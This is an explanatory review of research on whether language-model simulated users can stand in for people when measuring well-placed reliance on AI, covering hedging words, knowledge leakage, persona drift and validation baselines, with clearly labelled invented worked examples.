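# How valid simulated users are for measuring whether human trust in AI is well placed

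## Trust, reliance and simulated readers

A simulated user is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that researchers prompt or train to respond to an AI system's output as a person would. Researchers use simulated users to test chatbots, rate them and, increasingly, predict how much people will believe them. People's trust in AI is well placed when they accept a system's correct answers and reject or check its wrong ones. Measuring this requires recruiting human participants, which takes time and money. A language model can replace them only if it reacts as people do to confident wording, a friendly tone or a mention of experts.

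### An attitude and a choice

Engineers and psychologists worried about misplaced trust in machines long before chatbots. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people who work with automatic systems, describes failures caused by too much trust and by too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after the navigation system malfunctioned. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation.

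Lee and See define trust as a person's expectation that a machine or someone else will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. This expectation is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See connect the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent it, as when an operator trusts an automatic system but has no time to switch it on, or finds that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

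Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, also distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness, which people cannot observe directly, from its perceived trustworthiness, which is the judgment they form from whatever cues they have. Two people can judge the same system differently because one goes by experience and the other by a certification label. A patient might judge a chatbot competent on medicines (perceived trustworthiness) and feel comfortable depending on it (trust), but still ring a pharmacist before doubling a dose (no reliance). High stakes can stop people from relying on a system they trust, and time pressure can lead them to rely on one they don't.

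In the 2026 interview study *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, students complained about the AI's invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics but still relied on it heavily, partly because asking a machine was socially easier than asking a human expert. A trust questionnaire would have been a poor guide to how much these students relied on the AI.

More trust in an AI system helps people only if the system is good, and people can be bad at telling good systems from bad ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant that argued for one of two possible answers. Some participants were given an assistant with a record of always arguing for the right answer, and the rest were given one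 with a record of always arguing for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant with the good record 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant with the bad record persuaded them 48% of the time and the one with the good record 38%, a gap that Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference. People don't get such feedback on most questions they ask a chatbot. Making these participants more trusting would have led them into more mistakes whenever the assistant was wrong.

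*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people looking for health information, adopts the position from earlier work that designers should aim for appropriate reliance rather than as much trust as possible. It also cites an experiment in which harder and more uncertain tasks changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it.

### Counting well-placed reliance

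Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Reliance is well placed when people do neither. Underreliance gets less attention, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people check chatbots' answers, argues that it can do as much harm, since some users hesitate to take advice even from models that are substantially more accurate than people.

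In an invented example, an AI system gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. Its users accept 63 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones.

| Invented figures | Users accept | Users reject or check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 63 (well placed) | 7 (underreliance) | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 24 (overreliance) | 6 (well placed) | 30 |
| All answers | 87 | 13 | 100 |

Users accept 87 of the 100 answers (87%), but this rate alone doesn't show how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. They accept 63 of the 70 right answers (90%) and 24 of the 30 wrong ones (80%), a difference of only 10 percentage points. Their choices are well placed in 69 cases, because they accept 63 right answers and reject 6 wrong ones. That is one fewer than if they had accepted every answer without reading it.

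If a redesign halved the acceptance of wrong answers, from 24 to 12, and changed nothing else, the acceptance rate would fall from 87% to 75%, and a survey might well record less trust. Yet 81 of the 100 choices would now be well placed. An evaluator who measured only trust or overall acceptance would reject the redesign.

Published research does not always separate how much people rely on AI from whether that reliance is well placed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers, selected because each measured well-placed reliance by objective counts. Even among these, eight also reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither number shows whether the AI was right. Trust ratings don't show this either, since people may express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

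A weakness of the table is that someone who accepts a right answer may have known it already, in which case accepting it is no evidence of how they treat advice. Twenty of the 22 papers in the review therefore had people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Researchers can then look only at cases where the two answers differ, and measure how often people who started out wrong switch to the AI's right answer and how often people who started out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong.

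### Why honest wording can still mislead

Developers have mostly worked on the problem by improving the model's calibration, the agreement between its stated confidence and how often it is right. Of the answers that a calibrated model calls 80% certain, 80% are correct. This is useful, but researchers can measure it by checking answers against an answer key, without studying how readers respond. In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) object to calibration as a safety measure for this reason. They had people choose between using an AI agent's answer and looking it up, and found that the same expression of certainty led to different choices in different settings.

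Part of the problem is that readers may not take words literally, or may disagree about what they mean. "Possible" is a well-known example. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that when researchers ask people to put a number on it, the answers cluster near zero and near 50%. A model could consistently use the word only for claims that turn out to be true a quarter of the time and still leave half its readers too doubtful and the other half too credulous.

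*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that users may overtrust a precise confidence percentage even from a model that is well calibrated on average. People's confidence in an answer can also differ from the model's. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that the models' confidence matched their accuracy much better than did the confidence of people who had read the models' explanations. On multiple-choice questions, people's main error was overestimating the models' accuracy.

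Readers, then, have to rely largely on how an answer is presented. An epistemic marker is a phrase that signals how sure the speaker is, such as "I'm certain it's...". A hedge is an epistemic marker that signals doubt, such as "It could be...". Tone is the manner of the answer. Opening with "I'm happy to help!" makes an assistant sound warmer but doesn't indicate whether its answer is right. An authority cue is a sign of expertise or credible origin. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) gives a typical example: "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday."

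According to Schlicker and colleagues, such cues lead to accurate judgments if they bear on the system's actual quality and people notice them and weigh them properly. Authority cues in ordinary chatbot answers often give people little to weigh. Biswas and Lin examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. The assistant invoked research, reports, experts or another outside authority in 31.9% of them, and gave an explicit web address in 1.33%. The saved records may lack some links that users saw on screen, so the real gap could be narrower.

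### Three jobs for a language model

Researchers have to show people a particular wording to find out how they respond to it, and they may need new participants for a new model or interface. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues recruited 50 participants for each of three experiments, and the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review averaged about 309. A language model that could stand in for participants would save most of that effort. Evaluators use language models in three distinct ways, though they don't always distinguish between them.

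One job of a simulated user is to read a single answer and accept or reject it. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) showed language models a question and the opening words of an AI agent's answer, but not the answer itself, and asked them to choose between relying on the agent and looking it up. The output stands for a choice that a person would make, so researchers can compare it directly with how often people relied on the agent.

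A simulated user may instead hold a whole conversation. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for airlines and shops, a language model writes every message from a customer who wants, say, to change a flight. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 tasks. It compared how they behaved during the conversation and how they rated the agent afterwards, for example on efficiency and whether they would use it again. Some studies give simulated users less to do. *PRISM-X* (2026), which tested personalised chatbots, built simulated users from real participants' profiles. In one condition these simulated users talked to four chatbots and ranked them, and in another they only ranked transcripts of the real participants' conversations.

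Unlike a simulated reader, a model judge assesses a text against a set of criteria and gives its own verdict, for example that an answer is accurate or that it is better than another. Much of the method's credibility comes from results like one that *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites, in which strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks.

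All three are appealing because they are cheap, fast and repeatable. An evaluator can run the same model over the same answers after every change to a system, without recruiting anyone. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) gives the usual reasons for using model judges, which are that they are scalable, internally consistent and inexpensive. The practice is common in some fields. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from a 2025 language-technology conference. Of these, 18 used synthetic users, 17 used model judges, and only two ran studies with real end users.

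An LLM judge is easy to mistake for a simulated reader. Both read a text and return a score or a yes or no, often using the same underlying model, and they may differ only by a line in the prompt. Some prompts mix the two roles. In *PrefIx* (2026), a study of how AI agents adapt to users' preferences, the evaluation prompt calls the model an "impartial LLM judge" and then asks it what score the user would give.

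A judge assesses whether an answer is correct, while a simulated reader predicts whether people would accept it. In the invented table, an ideal judge rejects all 30 wrong answers, but an ideal simulated reader accepts 24 of them because people do. An evaluator who treated the judge's verdicts as human reactions would wrongly conclude that users reject all the wrong answers.

The same confusion can arise when a model makes its own reliance decisions. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) put seven models through 324 scenarios in which the models chose when to depend on, check or help an unreliable partner. They scored each choice against the policy with the lowest expected cost. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose optimally at every stage in 314 scenarios. This is excellent behaviour in an assistant, but it isn't evidence that the model can reproduce the choices of people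 who accept most of what they read.

Experiments show that the role given in the prompt affects a model's judgments. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and mark the replies that changed it. Eight models judged the replies twice, once playing the poster and once as an observer predicting the poster's reaction. All eight were harder to persuade as observers. Even when playing the poster, they agreed only weakly with the real posters, scoring from 0.079 to 0.178 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

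When researchers have compared judges' verdicts with people's reactions, the match has tended to be weak. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of misinformation, two annotators compared pairs of texts, one accepted by a judge and one rejected. In the 46 pairs where the annotators agreed on a winner, they preferred the accepted text 29 times, or 63%, a result that chance could produce. The sample is small and the annotators' trustworthiness ratings differed considerably, so the human measure may explain some of the weak match. Balepur and colleagues got a more discouraging result after interviewing 21 users of their research assistant. They asked model judges to predict how satisfied those users had been, and the judges never beat a rule that always guesses the most common rating. That rule is not easy to beat, since users were satisfied with 73% of what they saw, but it never identifies a dissatisfied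 user, which is what an evaluator would want the judge to do.

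## What a simulated reader must get right

Whether a simulated reader is good enough depends on what an evaluator wants to conclude from it. Suppose the redesign in the invented example added a hedge, and people accept 24 of the 30 wrong answers (80%) without the hedge and 12 (40%) with it. A simulation of this experiment could support five claims, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

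| Claim | What the simulation must reproduce | What an evaluator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The hedge lowers acceptance | Drop wordings that backfire |
| Ranking | Which of several wordings lowers acceptance most | Choose which wordings to test on people |
| Size | The hedge lowers acceptance by 40 points | Decide whether the change is worth making |
| Level | 80% without the hedge, 40% with it | Estimate how many wrong answers users will accept |
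| Spread | How much readers differ from one another | Find the users whom wrong answers mislead most |

The effect of a hedge is the difference between how often readers accept wrong answers without it and with it. Simulations only approximate these two rates, and modest errors in the rates can produce a large error in the effect. If real readers accepted 80% of wrong answers without the hedge and 40% with it, and simulated readers accepted 70% and 50%, each simulated rate would be off by only 10 points, but the simulated effect would be 20 points instead of 40. If the real effect were 10 points, the same two errors would reverse its direction.

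### How far each success goes

Simulations most often support claims about the direction of an effect. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) surveys how researchers validate simulated participants. The largest comparison of direction it describes covered 156 published studies. Language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but depending on the model, they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. An evaluator who used such a model to screen ten wordings might therefore see effects for nearly all of them, including wordings that people wouldn't react to.

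A simulation can also rank effects well but misjudge their size. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 70 American survey experiments. Across 156 comparisons, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.81, but the squared error of the raw predictions was only 10% lower than that of predicting no effect every time. When Shao and colleagues rescaled the predictions, using a factor estimated from human data in the other experiments, the reduction rose to 66%.

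A simulated reader that ranks conditions well can still get the level of reliance wrong. The largest model Wang and Hu tested put 15 conditions in much the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.87), but its reliance rates were off by an average of 31 points. The same gap appears when evaluators rank whole systems. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, a paper on testing search engines, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) cite work on conversational systems in which two scoring methods ranked the systems identically, even though their agreement on individual items was as low as 0.12. They also warn that researchers usually check such rankings on older systems, while evaluators need them for new ones.

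Simulated readers can give realistic answers and still misestimate the effects of an experiment, so an evaluator can't rely on realism alone, even though it can be checked without running an experiment. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured both on the same simulated answers. They had three small and now dated models answer for 59,508 participants in a climate-psychology experiment that spanned 62 countries. On a 100-point scale, the models missed individual people's answers by 24 to 26 points, nearly as good as the 23 to 24 points of ordinary regression models. But they missed the effects of the experiment's messages by about 9 points, against just over 4 for the regressions. The prompt that included examples from similar respondents gave the most realistic answers in all three models, but it increased the error in the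 effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.

Li and Ji also found that believing in climate change and acting on it were almost unrelated among their human participants, with a correlation of 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's answers the correlation was 0.39, and it reached 0.75 when the prompt had the model reason from a theory that links values, beliefs and behaviour. If the same happens with trust in chatbots, simulated users who report high trust will also rely heavily on the chatbot, and the gap between trust and reliance will look much smaller than it is.

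The claim that simulated readers vary as much as real ones is the hardest to support. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and had it answer 19 new studies as that person. The simulated answers varied less than the human ones on 154 of 164 outcomes, and the average correlation between a person's answers and those of their "twin" was only 0.20. The twins' accuracy averaged 75%, compared with 73% for the same model with no information about the person and 63% for random answers.

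Simulated readers must vary in their reliance as real readers do, because very different audiences can have the same average. If people accept 80% of wrong answers overall, each reader may accept 80% of them, or 80% of readers may accept all of them while the rest accept none. A simulation in which all readers behave alike can match the average without showing who needs a warning.

### Equal totals, different errors

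An overall acceptance rate combines two probabilities that evaluators need to check separately. P(accept | right) is the probability that a reader accepts an answer given that it is right, and P(accept | wrong) is the probability that a reader accepts it given that it is wrong. The simulation's error on each is its own probability minus people's:

error on right answers = P(accept | right) in the simulation − P(accept | right) among people

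error on wrong answers = P(accept | wrong) in the simulation − P(accept | wrong) among people

Suppose a simulated reader sees the 100 answers from before the redesign and accepts all 70 right answers and 17 of the 30 wrong ones.

| Invented figures | People | Simulated reader | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63 of 70 (90%) | 70 of 70 (100%) | +10 points |
| Wrong answers accepted | 24 of 30 (80%) | 17 of 30 (57%) | −23 points |
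| All answers accepted | 87 of 100 (87%) | 87 of 100 (87%) | 0 |
| Well-placed choices | 69 of 100 | 83 of 100 | +14 points |

The totals agree because the two errors cancel. Right answers make up 70% of the total and wrong answers 30%, so a 10-point error on right answers offsets a 23.3-point error on wrong ones (0.7 × 10 ≈ 0.3 × 23.3). An evaluator who compared only the totals would call the simulation accurate. But the simulation would show users accepting 57% of wrong answers when they actually accept 80%, and 83 of their choices as well placed when only 69 are.

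Knowledge leakage produces exactly this pattern. It occurs when a model's own knowledge of the answer shapes the reaction it gives for a person who lacks that knowledge. If a model rejects only the answers it can identify as wrong, and it can identify 13 of the 30 wrong ones, it accepts all 70 right answers and the other 17 wrong ones. People who lack that knowledge reject 7 right answers and 6 wrong ones, not much better than rejecting 13 at random. Leakage is a realistic worry, since Peng and colleagues found that their twins, unlike the people they stood for, tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with a right answer.

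Leakage distorts comparisons between designs as well. If the hedge also halved the simulated reader's acceptance of wrong answers, from 57% to 28%, the measured effect would be in the right direction but too small, at about 28 points instead of 40. Switching to a more knowledgeable model could increase the distortion. If the new model could identify 25 of the 30 wrong answers as false, it would accept only 5 of them, and measured overreliance would drop to 17% without any change in how people behave.

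### Two yardsticks

An evaluator can conclude little from an error of 8 points without knowing what error a useless simulation and a fresh group of people would each have.

For the useless simulation, researchers can take a rule that predicts no effect at all. Its error is simply the size of the human effect, so when effects are small it is hard to beat. Shao and colleagues show how this undermines a common test. Researchers choose a margin, and the simulation passes if the 90% confidence interval for its error lies entirely inside that margin. The no-effect rule passes the same test whenever

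|b| + 1.645 × SE < δ

where b is the effect in the human study, SE is the standard error of that effect (a measure of its uncertainty) and δ is the margin. An evaluator can work this out before running any simulation.

With a margin of a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual unit for how much people's answers vary, GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 comparisons. The no-effect rule passed on 72, including 42 of those 58. That leaves 16 comparisons where GPT-4 passed and the rule failed. A simulation that ignored the treatments but had GPT-4's random noise would have passed on fewer than two of these 16 on average. GPT-4 was therefore responding to the treatments, but its number of passes did not show this because it was lower than the rule's.

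Shao and colleagues found the same problem in their own simulation. They recreated an experiment in which Americans learned that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The message barely changed people's intentions to speak up about the issue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed the test on intentions, but so did two weaker models whose effects were in the wrong direction. The message did change people's beliefs about what others think, by 0.35 standard deviations, but the change in Sonnet's simulation was only 0.07, about a fifth as large.

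The other standard is the human replication baseline, the difference to expect between two human samples of the same size. Suppose people accept an answer 80% of the time and each sample contains 200 independent decisions. The standard error of the difference between the two samples' acceptance rates is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 4 percentage points, and the average gap is about 0.8 times that, or roughly 3 points. A simulation that misses one sample's rate by 3 points does as well as a second group of people would. With 2,000 decisions per sample, the average gap shrinks to 1 point, so a simulation must be more accurate to meet the standard.

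Running the simulation more often doesn't make up for a small human study. Shao and colleagues calculate that a study with two equal groups needs about 136 people in each before any independent simulation can pass at a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 540 at a margin of 0.1. A simulation's agreement with itself can't replace the human baseline either. Steffen Jahn and colleagues ran a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with both human and simulated respondents. According to *Consistently Wrong*, on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), the simulated samples could become very good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming equally good at reproducing people's.

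Wang and Hu applied both yardsticks to how reliance changes with the subject of a question. They estimated that two human samples would differ by 3.5 points on average. Their best simulator was off by 8.3 points, more than the no-effect rule, which was off by 4.6. Because the two yardsticks are only 1.1 points apart, even an excellent simulator could only slightly outperform the no-effect rule on these data.

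### When the wording changes the reader

In a human experiment, random assignment puts similar people in each group, so a difference in their reactions can be attributed to the wording being tested. In a simulation, the same persona can read both versions, but Lin, Yun and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* (ICML 2026) that the model may play a different person each time. A description such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves most of a person open, and the model fills in the rest from the whole prompt, including the text that the experiment varies. If a health-coaching chatbot talks to this man in technical terms, the model may play a serious athlete, and if the chatbot uses general terms, the model may play someone less active. Lin and colleagues call this user drift.

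A simulated user may infer who the listener is from the kind of message it receives. One explanation is that models learn from text in which different people receive different kinds of messages. Athletes get more technical coaching than other people do, so technical coaching is a clue that the listener is an athlete. That inference is sensible when predicting text, but it ruins an experiment in which the coaching style is supposed to reveal nothing about the listener.

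In their formal account, L is the description in the prompt, X is everything about the person, including what the description leaves out, A is the version shown and Y is the reaction. A real experiment measures, for each version a,

Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] × P(x | L)

This is the average reaction of each kind of person x, weighted by how common that kind is among people who fit the description. A simulation produces

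Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] × P(x | a, L)

The only difference is the a in the last term: how common each kind of person is now depends on the version shown. Comparing two versions therefore mixes the effect of the wording with the effect of having changed the readers. Lin and colleagues call the second part selection bias, and derive that

true effect = observed effect − selection bias

In an invented example, a chatbot states the maximum dose of a medicine either plainly or with the opening "I'm not sure, but it could be...". The persona is a 40-year-old woman. Half of the real women who fit this description are trusting and half are cautious, and the hedge lowers acceptance by 20 points in both groups. But the model plays a trusting woman 75% of the time after the plain answer and 25% of the time after the hedged one.

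| Invented figures | Accept plain answer | Accept hedged answer | Effect of hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting women | 90% | 70% | −20 points |
| Cautious women | 70% | 50% | −20 points |
| Real population | 80% | 60% | −20 points |
| Simulation | 85% | 55% | −30 points |

The selection bias is the change in acceptance when the readers change but the wording stays the same. When mostly cautious readers replace mostly trusting ones, acceptance falls from 85% to 75% with the plain answer and from 65% to 55% with the hedged answer. The bias is therefore −10 points in both cases, and subtracting it from the simulated effect of −30 points gives the true effect of −20. Drift can also hide part of an effect. If the model played mostly cautious women after the plain answer and mostly trusting ones after the hedged answer, the simulation would show an effect of only −10 points.

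An evaluator can't see directly whom the model is playing, so Lin and colleagues diagnose drift by asking about things that the wording could not have changed. They call these negative control outcomes, and they include race, citizenship and political party. Each simulated user reads one version and then answers such a question, and the researchers compare the answers across versions using the total variation distance:

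½ Σ_z |P(z | hedged, L) − P(z | plain, L)|

where z runs through the possible answers. The distance is 0 if the answers are distributed identically and 1 if they don't overlap. In the example, the evaluator could ask the woman whether she usually checks medical advice. If 25% answer yes after the plain version and 75% after the hedged one, the distance is 0.5. A good control question is hard to choose, because it must be related to the traits that drift and yet unaffected by the wording. Small samples also give a distance above zero even when there is no drift.

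Lin and colleagues tested six models in an opinion survey that opened with a leading statement about immigration, and in conversations with a chatbot that praised or criticised a book or film. Most models' answers to the control questions differed substantially between conditions. In the film conversations, the two smallest and oldest models hardly drifted. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger models drift more because they are better at inferring a person from context, but the evidence is mixed, since one of the two smallest models drifted a great deal in the survey.

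Their remedy is to fill in the missing details and hold them constant. After running both versions, the evaluator asks the simulated woman in each whether she usually checks medical advice, draws one reply at random from the pooled replies, and adds it to her description. Both versions then restart with the same, fuller description, and the evaluator repeats the process until the distance is small enough. In the example, half the personas would become cautious and half trusting in both conditions, and the simulation would recover the true 80% and 60%.

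In Lin and colleagues' tests, drift fell steadily in the survey. In the conversations, it fell for many models but barely changed for others. Adding details about region, income, education and marital status at first increased drift in several models, while adding questions closely related to the topic reduced it. The estimated effects changed over the early rounds and then settled, which is encouraging, but Lin and colleagues did not check the settled effects against a human experiment. Even when a simulation compares similar users, those users can react differently from people.

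Fuller descriptions can create a new error. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) varied the prices of 40 grocery products shown to simulated customers. When a product's price rose in the prompt, the model inferred higher prices for competing products too, and simulated demand rose and then fell, whereas real customers bought less. Stating the competitor's price in the prompt fixed this, but simulated customers then bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than its competitor, a rule that real shoppers don't follow so strictly. Similarly, a persona whose description mentions that she checks medical advice may check far more often than a real woman with that habit.

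Gui and Toubia propose telling the model about the experiment instead, including that the price is set at random. This reduced the error for every model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. Their new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behavior, so that change may account for some of the improvement. A model in the expert role forecasts the result of an experiment. That may suit an evaluator who wants only the size of an effect, but it doesn't help one who needs a simulated user to hold a conversation.

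## What hedging words mean to people and to models

A simulated reader can respond to a hedging word as people do only if it interprets the word in roughly the same way. Since the 1960s, psychologists have measured how people interpret words such as "likely" by asking them to assign a probability to each, and researchers now ask language models to do the same. The answers show what probability the listener thinks the speaker has in mind, but not whether the listener agrees with the speaker or would act on the claim.

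### How people read probability words

Large groups of people rank hedging words in a stable order. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* takes its human figures from Mosteller and Youtz, who combined 20 studies of 52 expressions and found that different populations broadly agreed about most of them. In medicine, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed 24 studies and found that people on average read "rare" as 10% and "very likely" as 84%.

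Individuals differ far more than these averages suggest. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several literature reviews which found that each person gives a word much the same meaning every time, but that meanings vary widely between people. One person takes "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%. Experts differ too. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study from Scotland, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100. Forecast users' answers ranged from under 10% to 100%.

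Official bodies have tried to standardise hedging words by assigning them probability ranges. "Likely" means 66–100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60–90% to NATO, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. But David Budescu and colleagues found that people's readings of the IPCC's terms often differed from its definitions, and that giving them the table of definitions helped only slightly. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that readers in this work took high-probability terms too low and low-probability terms too high. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the American intelligence community's definitions on 924 people and found that their readings matched the definitions less well for negative phrases such as "unlikely".

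The probability people attach to a word also depends on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) recounts a finding by Thomas Wallsten and colleagues that people read a phrase as a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. This may explain the avalanche forecasters, since a 10% chance of an avalanche is high for most slopes. People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the consequences are worse, even if the events are equally common. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, weather forecasters in Southeast Asia also tended to place events they considered more severe in higher likelihood categories, though deliberately varying the severity had no clear effect in Malaysia or the Philippines. A simulated reader with one fixed number for "likely" would therefore misrepresent many readers, even if that number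 were the correct average.

### Measuring agreement with people

The main comparison of people and language models on this task is *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first tested 94 people in the United States on 14 expressions, from "very unlikely" to "almost certain". They put each expression into sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked what probability Sonia gave the event. Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 100, in steps of five.

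The first 60 statements were ones that nobody could check, such as that an unnamed person's boss has two pets. Readers had no opinion of their own to confuse with the speaker's, so their answers showed what the words meant to them. Each participant judged every expression twice, which gave 188 readings per expression. Belem and colleagues then put the same questions to ten models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3, and scored each answer by proportional agreement:

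agreement for answer k to expression u = P(k | u)

Here P(k | u) is the share of human readings of expression u that were exactly k, so the score is the chance that a randomly chosen person would give the same answer as the model. An invented set of readings of "likely" illustrates how the score works.

| Reading of "likely" (invented) | 50% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People out of 100 who give it | 10 | 15 | 30 | 25 | 20 |

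A model that always answers 70% scores 0.30, the highest score possible. One that answers 70% half the time and 80% the other half scores 0.25. People average less than either, because each person matches only those who gave the same answer: 0.10² + 0.15² + 0.30² + 0.25² + 0.20² = 0.225. A simulation that reproduced the human distribution perfectly would also score 0.225, which is lower than the score of the model that always answers 70%.

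On the real data, the best possible score was 27.6 percentage points, and individual people averaged 17.6. Gemini scored 25.4 and GPT-4 24.4. Seven of the ten models beat the average individual by a statistically significant margin, while the two smallest did not even give higher numbers to more confident phrases. The seven had learned what people typically mean by these words, which is valuable in a simulated reader. But they also scored well because their answers clustered on a few numbers, whereas people's were spread out.

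Part of that uniformity came from the method, since Belem and colleagues recorded only each model's most probable answer. When they instead sampled answers according to each model's probabilities, most models varied more, but GPT-4 didn't. *Humans and LLMs diverge on probabilistic inferences* (2026) found a similar problem in eight newer reasoning models on a related task. It had 25 to 30 people judge how likely each of 210 conclusions was, given some information, and the models consistently failed to produce the range of answers that people gave.

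### When the model knows the answer

Belem and colleagues next used 60 statements that readers could check against general knowledge, such as that the capital of Peru is Lima. They wrote the statements from easy trivia questions, using the correct answer for the true ones and an incorrect answer for the false ones. The question was still what the speaker believed, so the truth of the statement should have made no difference. If Sonia thinks it likely that the capital of Peru is Quito, she is wrong, but "likely" expresses the same degree of belief as it did in the statement about rain.

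Agreement with the human baseline fell by 0.9 points for people and by an average of 4.3 points for the models. GPT-4 fell from 24.4 to 22.1 but still beat the average individual, who scored 16.7 on these statements. ChatGPT and GPT-4o had beaten the average individual on the uncheckable statements but scored lower than the average individual on these.

The reason was knowledge leakage. Six of the best models gave the same phrase a number averaging 7.0 points lower when the statement was false than when it was true. The difference was much smaller for people.

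An average error can hide this because readings that are too high for true statements and too low for false ones cancel out. GPT-4's average reading of each phrase differed from people's by 4.6 points on the uncheckable statements and 3.8 points on the checkable ones, so by that measure it matched people better on the checkable ones.

The size of the leak depended on the phrase. The difference between true and false statements was 49.5 points for "possible", while most models were close to 5.7 for "uncertain". If one of 14 expressions had a gap as large as the one for "possible", it would account for half of a 7-point average. "Possible" is also the word people disagree about most. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* gives a range of 17% to 89% for what people mean by it. A likely explanation is that the model relies more on its own knowledge when a word does little to fix the probability.

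The result appeared again in two further checks. On 400 additional statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models showed a significant difference, from about 6 points for OLMo to 17 for the larger Llama 3. When the models answered at random, the gaps were 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT. The 7-point figure is therefore towards the low end of what Belem and colleagues measured.

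The leak also affected what ChatGPT wrote. Belem and colleagues had it write headlines for two passages of the same form, each reporting that scientists thought something "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity drives climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible" link between early vaccination and a higher risk of autism. A simulated reader that softened false claims in this way would be a poor guide to what a parent takes from the vaccination passage, even if an editor might prefer the more cautious headline.

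### From a small leak to a large error

A leak of seven points matters because overreliance concerns only wrong answers, and on those the leak always makes the simulated reader more sceptical than the hedge warrants. The models' lack of spread makes the problem worse.

Suppose readers accept an answer whenever they read its hedge as at least a 70% chance of being right. People who know nothing about the subject read "likely" as 70% on average, whether the answer is right or wrong, and their readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. A simulated reader has a 7-point leak, meaning that it reads "likely" as 73.5% on average when the answer is right and 66.5% when it is wrong.

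| Invented figures | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People who can't tell right from wrong | 50% | 50% |
| Simulated reader, standard deviation 20 points | 57% | 43% |
| Simulated reader, standard deviation 3 points | 88% | 12% |

If the simulated readings varied as much as people's, the leak would lower acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points. When the readings are within a few points of each other, the same leak moves most of them past the cut-off, and acceptance falls by 38 points. An evaluator would conclude that the hedge protects people from wrong answers, though in this example it doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong. Real readers don't all apply a fixed cut-off, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism. Still, an evaluator can't judge the harm done by a leak without knowing how much the simulated readings vary.

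### Newer models and the same words

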